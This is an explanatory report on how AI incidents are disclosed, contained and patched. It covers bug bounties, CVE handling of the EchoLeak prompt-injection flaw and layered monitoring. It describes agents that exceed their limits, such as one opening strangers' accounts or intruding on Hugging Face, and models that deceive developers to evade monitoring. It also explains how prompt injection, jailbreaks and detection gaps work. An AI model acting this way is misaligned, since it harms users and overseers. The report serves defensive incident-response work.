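# How AI incidents are handled: vulnerability disclosure, emergency shutdown and patching

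## What an AI incident is and who takes part in handling it

AI incident handling is the response to an AI system already in use that turns out to be dangerous or faulty. Someone has to learn of the problem, stop the harm and repair the system, and each task has its own mechanism. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it. An emergency stop, or kill switch, rapidly interrupts all or part of a system's operation. A patch is any change to a system in use that removes or reduces a flaw, such as adding an instruction or filter, or retraining the model.

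Cybersecurity teams developed most of these procedures for ordinary software, and organisations that build and use AI are now adapting them. The procedures fit AI imperfectly, partly because people disagree about what counts as an incident and partly because no single party can see or repair the whole of a typical AI system.

### From flaw to incident

Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as databases, email and outside services. The shop's agent runs on a language model rented from an AI company, and it can look up orders, issue refunds and send messages. A customer who words a request the right way can get it to reveal another customer's address and order history. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, uses a very similar case as its example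 of prompt injection in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Prompt injection means manipulating the text a model receives to get round its safeguards or change its behaviour.

A flaw is a property of an AI system that can lead to harm or misuse, whether or not it is a security weakness. For example, if the shop's agent sometimes mixes up two customers who share a name, it can do damage without any attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to make the system break its security rules, such as the agent's response to the carefully worded request. A hazard is a situation in which harm could plausibly follow but has not, such as when the shop links the vulnerable agent to its full customer database and opens the chat window to the public. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. If a stranger sends the request and receives somebody's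 address, that is an incident, and it would still be one if a filter blocked the answer before the stranger saw it.

Official definitions disagree on whether an event must have caused harm to count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the EU AI Act count harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm". California's SB 53 uses a much narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. One is a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The shop's leak would qualify for the AI Incident Database but fit none of California's four categories. The definition used determines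 which events are recorded and, in law, who must report what and how fast.

Even with a shared definition, incidents are hard to count. If the same trick works four hundred times in a week, or on thirty shops that rent the same model, it could count as one incident or many. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Incidents also differ in cause. At a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* one category for attacks on an AI system's own security and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, with separate guidance to follow for each. The stranger's request is an attack, and the mix-up of two namesakes is a malfunction. Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, pointed out at the same workshop that the classification depends on the system's safeguards. Someone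 who has the shop's agent write fraudulent emails is misusing it. If the shop has set the agent to refuse such requests, the same act is also a security incident, because the person has bypassed a guardrail.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set for it. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guidance jointly. They write "super intelligence", or SI, where NIST's workshop slides in May still had "AI". An agent that opened strangers' accounts unprompted, to close a refund case faster, would probably qualify as a control incident, but the tricked shop agent would not, since an adversary directed it.

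Attacks may be a minority of AI incidents, though they get much of the attention in this field. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The sample includes only cases that reached the media and ends before companies released language-model agents to the public, so the share today could be quite different.

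### Who can see what, and who can change what

Six parties matter in most incidents. The table places each of them in the shop example.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the model or system and can change it | The AI company | The model itself, and traffic from all customers who reach it through the company's own interface | The model, its filters, and access to it |
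| Deployer: puts the system to use in its own product or work | The shop | Its own instructions to the agent, its logs, its customers' complaints | Instructions, filters, tool permissions; whether the agent stays on the site |
| Operator: runs the system day to day | Support staff on shift | Live conversations and alerts | Can interrupt the agent and hand chats to people |
| Infrastructure provider: supplies the computing | A cloud company | Computing load and account activity, seldom the meaning of a conversation | Can cut off servers or accounts |
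| Outside researcher | Someone testing the chat window | Only what the agent returns | Nothing directly; can report and publish |
| Regulator | A data-protection or AI authority | What firms report, plus complaints and press coverage | Nothing directly; can order others to act where the law allows |

The names for these roles vary. EU law calls the developer the "provider" and uses "operator" for every party in the supply chain. One organisation can also hold several roles. A company that offers a chatbot built on its own model is both developer and deployer.

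During an incident, each party's role depends on what it has access to. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect deployers to disable the affected application, contain compromised connections and coordinate with the developer. The developer has stronger tools. It can retrain the model, return to an earlier version known to be safe, revoke access or restrict what agents may do. CoSAI divides routine duties similarly, making providers responsible for the soundness of the model and its standard guardrails, and customers responsible for prompts, application-level filters and incident detection.

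Knowledge of an incident is more scattered than control over the system. NIST's current general guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), explains that a service provider can notice malicious activity sooner than any one customer because it can compare events across all of them. In the example, the AI company might see the same odd phrasing arrive from thirty shops in an afternoon, while each shop sees one strange chat. But only the shop can tell that the address in the reply belongs to someone else. The researcher who found the trick knows exactly which words work, but not how often anyone has used them. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detection needs several actors because none can see every signal.

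Nelson and colleagues therefore advise organisations to agree by contract, before an incident, who is responsible for what, including whether a provider may switch off a service on its own decision. Otherwise, the shop might have to argue about this while addresses are leaking.

### The response cycle

Security teams organise their work on incidents as a cycle. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed an early version of this cycle for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They based it on a 2012 NIST guide and divided the work into four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, act, and recover.

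During preparation, before an incident occurs, the developer studies what could go wrong, sets thresholds that trigger a response, writes a plan that names who may take which decision, and arranges fallbacks with customers who would be harmed by losing the service. For the shop, preparation means knowing who may cut off the agent's access to the customer database at three in the morning, and what customers will get instead.

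Monitoring draws on logs, repeated tests, user complaints, press reports and outside researchers. Analysts then sort real incidents from false alarms and harmless tests, and escalate the real ones. This work needs people as well as software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish two parts of the team's response. Containment limits the spread of the harm, and remediation addresses its root cause. Blocking the stranger's account and removing the agent's access to the database are containment. Changing the agent so that the trick no longer works is remediation, which usually takes longer. The team also alerts the authorities and, where similar models may share the flaw, other developers.

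Recovery covers testing the repair, deciding whether to bring the system back, notifying customers, and reviewing why the earlier threat analysis missed the problem. The findings inform preparation for future incidents.

Disclosure, stopping and patching each fit into this scheme. A researcher's report arrives during monitoring. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes once a fix exists or an agreed period has passed, so publication tends to fall in recovery. Stopping is the most drastic form of containment, in a range that starts with blocking a single user. Patching starts as remediation and ends in recovery, when tests show whether the repair works. In practice, the stages don't always happen in this order. The shop may well take the agent off its site before anyone has analysed the incident, and it would be right to do so.

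O'Brien and colleagues illustrated their cycle with invented scenarios, so it is a plan, not evidence of what works. It covers only models that a developer serves through an interface it controls. It does not apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot withdraw or update every copy.

Later guidance keeps these stages but treats them less strictly as a cycle. According to Nelson and colleagues, the older NIST model dates from a time when incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished handling them within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them. In their six-function model, govern, identify and protect are continuous background work, while detect, respond and recover make up the response itself. CoSAI adds AI-specific measures to this model,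 including an inventory of models, datasets and prompts before an incident, a quick switch to a safe snapshot of the model during it, and retraining from a trusted baseline afterwards.

NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident handling into five stages because they treat reporting as a separate stage after recovery. Their ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say deployers may use them too. Reporting an incident does not contain it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of leading AI developers, warns that a mandate to report does not substitute for the capability to respond.

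It is unclear how many organisations have that capability. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that not many have updated their response plans for AI incidents, though this is one lawyer's impression, not a survey finding. Gekker and colleagues call current practice fragmented and sometimes improvised. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still listed as future work the basic tasks of updating the institute's general incident-response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

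### Why an AI flaw is unlike a software bug

An engineer who hears of the shop's leak will look for the code that lets one customer read another's record, and part of the problem may well be there. If the shop gave its agent a database login with access to every account, it can limit that login to the account of the customer who is chatting. That stops this particular leak, whatever the model does. Many AI incidents probably have an ordinary software component like this, and it is usually the easier part to fix.

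The rest of the problem is in the model. A model acquires its behaviour through training. No programmer wrote a rule that makes it obey a request worded in a certain way, so there is no rule to delete. Brennen observes that understanding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. She recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, setting out what to do with it until the cause is known. Retraining is possible but imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues note that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of a model's answers), steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability. They add that a repair can cause new faults, so it also needs testing.

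Testing is harder too, because a model's output is partly random. Given the same instructions and message, a model will generally not produce exactly the same answer twice. CoSAI therefore tells responders to preserve the raw outputs, since running the conversation again may not reproduce the leak. If the trick works on one attempt in fifty, a tester who tries it ten times on an unrepaired agent has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of seeing nothing wrong. It takes 149 independent attempts to bring the chance of missing the flaw below 5%, and those attempts cover only one wording of the request.

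The shop uses the same model as the AI company's other customers. A flaw in the model can affect all their products at once, and a change to the model can alter products that had no problem. Withdrawing the model would stop the leak but also break those products. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence on such models to grow as more users adopt them for more sensitive work, which gives developers a stronger reason not to restrict them.

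Agents pose difficulties that chatbots mostly did not. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents, points out that whether an action is harmful often depends on intent and context. Looking up an address is fine when the person asking lives there. Agents also keep producing new plans, and the side effects of their actions build up across steps and tools. *SoK* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, therefore extends the investigation beyond the model to prompts, data sources, tool permissions and the authority to make decisions. If the shop's agent has paid out refunds through a payment company and sent addresses through an email service, some of the evidence is in those firms' logs. Switching off the agent does not recover the money or recall the emails.

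## How flaws in AI systems are reported and disclosed

Only the shop or the AI company can fix the flaw that let the researcher get another customer's address from the shop's agent, and one of them has to learn about it first. Software security has used coordinated disclosure for this for about thirty years. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that vendors can then act before attackers do, and that a finder who follows the custom can show good faith if a vendor threatens legal action. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have such a process. The reports that companies must make to governments follow other rules, which the next section covers.

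### From discovery to publication

A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of such clauses deters people from looking for flaws. They add that many researchers who do find a flaw never report it, or tell only one developer when other developers' models share it.

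The finder then needs somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. Ninety-six of them, or 36%, had no public channel for reports, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The sample leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, and those companies probably do no better. People often don't know about the channels that do exist. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

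When a report arrives, the company triages it by deciding whether it is in scope, whether it is new and whether it deserves an engineer's time. Sometimes a platform that the company pays to run its programme, such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne, helps with this. Earlier research reviewed by Piao and colleagues found that people who report flaws complain mostly about slow answers, thin feedback and arguments over severity. In Piao and colleagues' own sample, 65% of the policies that mention AI commit the company to a response time, compared with 31% of the rest. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix.

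An engineer then tries to reproduce the flaw, and AI reports can easily stall at this step. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the finder's location and how the finder accessed the model (through the company's website, its API or another firm's product). Most forms have a field for the model's name but collect the other details as free text or not at all.

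This step is harder when an attack works only some of the time. OpenAI (2026) accepts a report that hostile text can hijack a user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. If the shop researcher's trick works on one attempt in fifty, it would not qualify, even though an attacker with a script could run it a thousand times in an afternoon and succeed about 20 times. Even a flaw above the threshold can fail a short check. If a trick works 60% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a one-in-six chance of seeing fewer than five successes.

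The company next rates the flaw's severity, which affects its place in the queue and often the finder's payment. Software teams mostly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that yields a score from 0 to 10. Some developers, including Microsoft, have added their own scales for AI systems. If the developer thinks a repair is possible, it also decides how and when to make it. A deployer such as the shop can add a filter or cut the agent's permissions, but otherwise has to wait for the developer's repair.

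By custom, the person who finds a flaw controls only one step, publication, and may go public when the agreed period ends even if the vendor has done nothing. Most of the finder's leverage comes from this option, which some AI companies' terms remove.

### Proposals for a better system

In 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, security, law and other fields proposed an overhaul in the paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It starts with a standard report form. According to Longpre and Appel, two of the authors, each report would contain:

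- the system concerned
- timestamps
- a description of the flaw
- instructions for reproducing it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient set priorities
- for flaws in a model's outputs, statistics on how often the unwanted output appears for relevant prompts

The last field would help most with flaws that appear only some of the time. An engineer who reads only that "the agent leaks addresses" might try ten times, see no leak and close the ticket. Reporting "six leaks in 300 attempts" would show that ten attempts are too few to rule out the flaw.

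The other proposals concern how companies should treat finders. A developer would publish rules of engagement, which state what testers may do, and offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester broke those rules. Finders could report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and repairs the flaw, which they can't do if the company provides only an email address. Bounties, which many companies pay for reports, would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

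A trick that works on one language model often works on others, and Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable". They want an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports and pass them to every affected party, including developers, app makers, the sites that host models and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags might be used to route reports. Meta would subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency would subscribe to those tagged for effects on cybersecurity.

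FLARE-AI, a reporting tool by an overlapping group, does part of the centre's job. It first asks the finder whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool ends the submission and shows guidance on the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise the finder fills in six required fields and any optional ones that seem useful, up to about thirty in all. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable report and can send it to whichever developers, agencies and databases the finder chooses. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether this produces more reports or faster triage. The tool also cannot set a publication date or press an unresponsive company for an answer, which would be much of a coordination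 centre's job.

Cattell and colleagues address a different problem, the lack of an agreed definition of an AI flaw. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, but a simple way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. They propose judging each system against its own documentation. A vendor would publish an extended model card (a document describing what a model is for) that states the system's intent and known limits. A flaw would then be any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. If a company advertises an image generator as free of demographic bias, statistically sound evidence of bias is a reportable flaw. The same evidence might not count as a flaw in a bare model released for others to build on.

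Under their procedure, the finder submits inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether these samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour violates the model card. The vendor may reject the report on technical grounds, as out of scope, or because the samples are statistically biased. The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's confidential data. The appeal is the largest departure from current practice, because the vendor no longer makes the final decision. Accepted samples go into an automatic test that the vendor repeats on later versions, because a flaw can come back.

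A company can avoid most reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues try to close this gap with a "common use" clause, which brings any sufficiently widespread use into scope even if the vendor didn't plan for it, but they don't specify how widespread the use must be. An event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference tested the procedure with detailed model cards, statistical reports and a panel, and Longpre and colleagues regard it as proof that the approach is feasible. However, the vendor took part willingly, and the procedure would be harder to apply to a company that doesn't want to receive reports.

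### What bounties cover, pay and exclude

Existing programmes accept flaws that resemble ordinary security holes more readily than other flaws. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' policies place each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine policies that named it. Prompt injection was in scope in ten and out of scope in four. The counts were ten in and twelve out for harmful or insecure output, three in and eight out for jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse), and one in and six out for hallucination. Companies mostly justified exclusions by saying that the behaviour is expected, has no demonstrable security impact or does not recur reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that a full fix may be infeasible.

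OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that fall short of a security vulnerability. It paid up to $7,500 at launch, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In November OpenAI raised its top bug bounty to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), but that sum is for exceptional critical findings and may not extend to the safety programme. Google's rates in the table come from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, and the others from Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and the policies already named.

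| Programme | What it covers | What it pays | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions | Up to $7,500 at launch | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns |
| Anthropic, security | Infrastructure and code | $100 if a report only changes documentation; the policy has no other scale | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
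| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats | Up to $35,000 each | Ordinary security flaws, narrower jailbreaks |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws with a direct impact on customers' security | $250 to $30,000, occasionally more | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker, content problems, flaws in OpenAI's models |
| Google, AI products | "Rogue actions", theft of sensitive data, some lesser flaws | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses; $15,000 for data theft | Jailbreaks |

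Most of these exclusions assume that a flaw deserves payment only when an attacker can use it against somebody else. This makes sense for the shop's leak, where the victim is another customer, but less sense for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon, since the victims would not be users. Anthropic's second programme and OpenAI's private campaigns suggest that both companies see this. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its maximum reward rose from $15,000 in a 2024 announcement to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and is now $35,000. Someone who finds a jailbreak for another kind of harm can email the company, but there is no published reward for such reports.

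Paying more for better reports can also improve their quality. Microsoft pays $30,000 for a critical code-injection flaw if the report is of high quality and $10,000 if it is poor. The closest evidence on the wider scope that Longpre and Appel want also comes from Microsoft, but it is only loosely about AI. After the company began to reward serious findings outside its traditional programmes, it received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

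Legal protection for researchers who report flaws is uneven. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. Microsoft's Copilot programme includes one. Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules, but what counts as good faith is at its "sole determination", which is a weaker assurance than the evidence-based promise that Longpre and Appel propose. Anthropic's policy also places jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear how far the promise protects someone who reports one by email. OpenAI's announcement of its safety programme contains no legal terms, though it requires people who test agents' connections to outside services to follow those services' terms too. A developer's promise can't bind anyone else, so an outside service could still take legal action over research that the developer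 welcomes.

### CVE numbers, prompt injection and EchoLeak

When a vendor confirms a vulnerability in ordinary software, the vulnerability usually gets a public number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which the US non-profit MITRE manages. Many software companies are allowed to issue numbers for their own products, and MITRE handles disputes. With the number, vendors, customers and security firms can be sure they mean the same flaw. Databases list further details under each number, including the affected products, the type of weakness and a CVSS severity score.

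The CVE programme, as quoted by Cattell and colleagues, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It is disputed whether AI flaws fit this definition. On one view, described by Piao and colleagues, only the outcome matters, so a command that makes a system reveal secret data counts the same whether it fooled a database or a language model. On the other view, AI flaws are different in kind, because attacks on them exploit rules that a model has inferred from data, and a model's working and broken states are not clearly distinct.

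Early practice was inconsistent. A flaw that let researchers copy the model behind Proofpoint's email filter received a CVE number, while one that let others bypass Cylance's malware detector received only a notice from CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Cattell and colleagues (2024) counted only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems, though flaws in the software libraries around models had many.

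In practice, the handling of prompt injection now largely follows the outcome view. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could use an email to make the assistant leak data it had access to, without the victim doing anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April, new problems appeared in May, and Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had dealt with them. The CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, dates from 11 June 2025. Microsoft assigned the number itself and described the flaw as "AI command injection". The copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA found no known exploitation but judged that an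 attacker could automate the attack.

Microsoft fixed the flaw entirely on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, the company therefore published its notice only for transparency. Administrators normally use a CVE record to look up the affected versions and check whether their company runs one of them. EchoLeak's record has only a dash where the versions would be, and it labels the product an exclusively hosted service. Now that the flaw is fixed, outsiders cannot reproduce it or test the fix against the old version. The CVE number still gives the flaw a common name and a date, but customers have to rely on Microsoft for the rest, including its statement that the flaw affected none of them.

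Sources disagree on the severity of CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Copilot. *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025) gives it a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5 (high). The lower score is based on the assumptions that an attacker can steal data but not alter it, and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component. If a scorer assumes instead that the attacker can alter a little data and that the damage spreads to other components, the same formula gives 9.3. Both sets of assumptions are defensible for an assistant connected to a whole company's files, which suggests that the score depends more on where people draw the system's boundary than on the attack.

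In many other cases, whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability depends on context. Cattell and colleagues note that a basic chatbot may have nothing for an attacker to compromise, whereas an assistant with access to email or a calendar does. Harmful behaviour without a breach is harder to fit into the CVE definition. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in answer to an innocent question, nobody has stolen data, tampered with anything or knocked a service offline, so the definition doesn't apply. A jailbreak arguably damages the integrity of a safeguard, and McGregor similarly counts a bypassed guardrail as a security incident. But giving each jailbreak a CVE number would be of limited use, because the same words may work on several models today and on none next month, and a customer who looked up the number would find no update to install. A separate register of flaws, such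 as the one Cattell and colleagues propose on the model of CVE, seems more suitable for jailbreaks and harmful behaviour of this kind.

### Whether to publish a flaw that others share

EchoLeak is close to the best case for keeping a flaw secret, because one company could fix it and did, and no attack is known to have happened during the five months before disclosure. Deciding whether to disclose a flaw is harder when it is present in many companies' models or has no complete fix.

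Even EchoLeak was only partly secret. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Aim protected Copilot's customers from one attack by keeping quiet, but anyone who read security blogs could learn the general idea. Developers of similar assistants could not test their own products for the new variant unless somebody told them about it privately.

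Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw, so the finder has to warn them. In its security programme, Anthropic asks finders to wait for written confirmation before they disclose a vulnerability, but leaves them free to report similar ones to other organisations. Its jailbreak programme is more restrictive. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even a resolved one. Anthropic has good reason to keep a method of extracting biological-weapons information off the internet. On their face, though, the terms would also stop a finder from warning another developer whose model is vulnerable to the same method, and a universal jailbreak is the sort of flaw for which that warning would matter most.

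A private warning doesn't guarantee a fix. Piao and colleagues describe a team that told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack that worked on all of them. The team got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the flaw at the time. In ordinary software, the threat of publication pushes vendors to act, and research that Longpre and colleagues cite found that disclosure greatly speeds up patches. When Google researchers found that they could get ChatGPT to repeat its training data, they told OpenAI and waited the standard 90 days before publishing.

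A fixed period of that kind has a particular advantage for AI. If the finder must wait for a fix and the developer believes that no full fix is possible, the wait never ends, so a deadline is needed to force a decision. The finder need not publish working instructions when the deadline passes. Deployers mostly need to know that the flaw exists, which systems have it and how to limit the damage, and the exact wording of an attack adds little to that. Where the harm could be catastrophic and nobody has a remedy, there is a decent case for sharing details only among affected developers and a trusted agency, perhaps for a long time. Someone other than the developer must then decide when the secrecy has gone on too long, which may be the strongest argument for a coordination centre. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would itself be an attractive target.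 A later section traces how the parties handled the bypass reported in Anthropic's Fable 5.

### More reports than people can check

All of these schemes assume that somebody reads the reports. During 2026, AI began to produce them faster than people could.

The clearest numbers come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's models to look for vulnerabilities in important software. These flaws are in ordinary programs, not in AI systems. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public figures of 2 November. Anthropic had 37,966 findings, of which its ledger listed 7,349. Removing duplicates and withdrawn entries left 5,276. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 were with the software's maintainers (the people, often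 volunteers, who look after it), and 193 had yet to reach them.

Two months earlier, the ledger listed 2,096 flaws reported and 202 fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Over those two months, reports to maintainers more than doubled, while recorded fixes rose by 15. Garrity concludes that the project is overwhelming the people it was meant to help.

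KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same data, argues that part of that criticism goes too far. The ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so it leaves out any fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products after finding flaws. Many of the 4,866 reports had also probably been with maintainers for less than the customary 90 days. Still, neither point explains why fixes nearly stopped.

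According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), human review is the bottleneck. By 8 October the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had checked about 6,000 by hand. It responded with a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and sort them themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. This shifts the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity, Poireault reports. Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2% for its findings. Stenberg's results are far below that rate, though one project is a small sample and the two figures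 may not measure the same thing.

Bounty programmes are under the same pressure. Google froze its open-source bounty amid a flood of badly researched AI-generated reports, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission and reserves the right to close AI-written reports that are false or theoretical. Yet many AI-assisted reports are good. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest programme year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* links the increase to AI. Filtering out bad reports would solve only part of the problem, because a person must also confirm and rate each valid report and write a fix.

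Each report about an AI system will probably take more work to triage than one about conventional software. A maintainer can often settle a claim about curl by running the finder's demonstration once. The shop researcher's trick works one time in fifty, so ruling it out takes well over a hundred runs, and somebody has to judge whether each answer was a leak. Automated testing can do much of this work if the finder supplies the prompts, the raw outputs and the success rate, so a company that expects thousands of such reports would benefit from requiring all three before a person reviews a report.

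## How incidents are detected and reported to authorities

The researcher who tricked the shop's agent was looking for a flaw and knew at once what had happened. Without such a witness, the agent could hand out addresses for days before a customer complains or someone on the support team reads the relevant chat. Most legal deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that detects few incidents also reports few, and may do so without breaking the law.

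### How incidents come to light

Large developers monitor their models in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Filters and classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers) run during the conversation. Slower monitors, which can use more computing power, then re-examine whatever the classifiers flagged. Other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that the live checks missed. A live classifier would probably miss the shop's leak, because a polite question and a reply containing an address are both normal for a shop. A search of the logs is more likely to catch it, since it could show that one account asked about forty customers in an afternoon.

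Every monitor also raises false alarms. Suppose the shop's agent handles 20,000 chats a day and leaks an address in ten of them. If the monitor catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless chats, staff would get about 209 alerts a day, nine of them real. If staff make the monitor less sensitive to save time, it will probably miss some of those nine leaks.

People therefore still find many incidents, and they need somewhere to report them. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly describe a reporting channel. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly cover what the paper calls downstream attribution. Microsoft offers a tool for monitoring AI applications, and NVIDIA's models watermark their outputs so that others can tell where they came from. The frameworks don't show everything the companies do internally, but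 a shop that rents a model shouldn't assume that the developer is watching the shop's agent.

Sometimes the victim notices an incident first. According to Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In other cases, a developer finds from its logs that an agent entered someone else's system without the owner noticing.

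Harm spread thinly across many people is the hardest to detect. If the shop's agent wrongly refuses one refund in two hundred, each affected customer sees only their own refusal, so nobody notices the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues note that such incidents may be discovered only through the people affected, whose complaints can reach the press and then public databases. The OECD's incident monitor searches news reports and the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but neither is likely to pick up small, scattered refund refusals.

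Near misses in AI mostly go unrecorded. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

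### What evidence to keep

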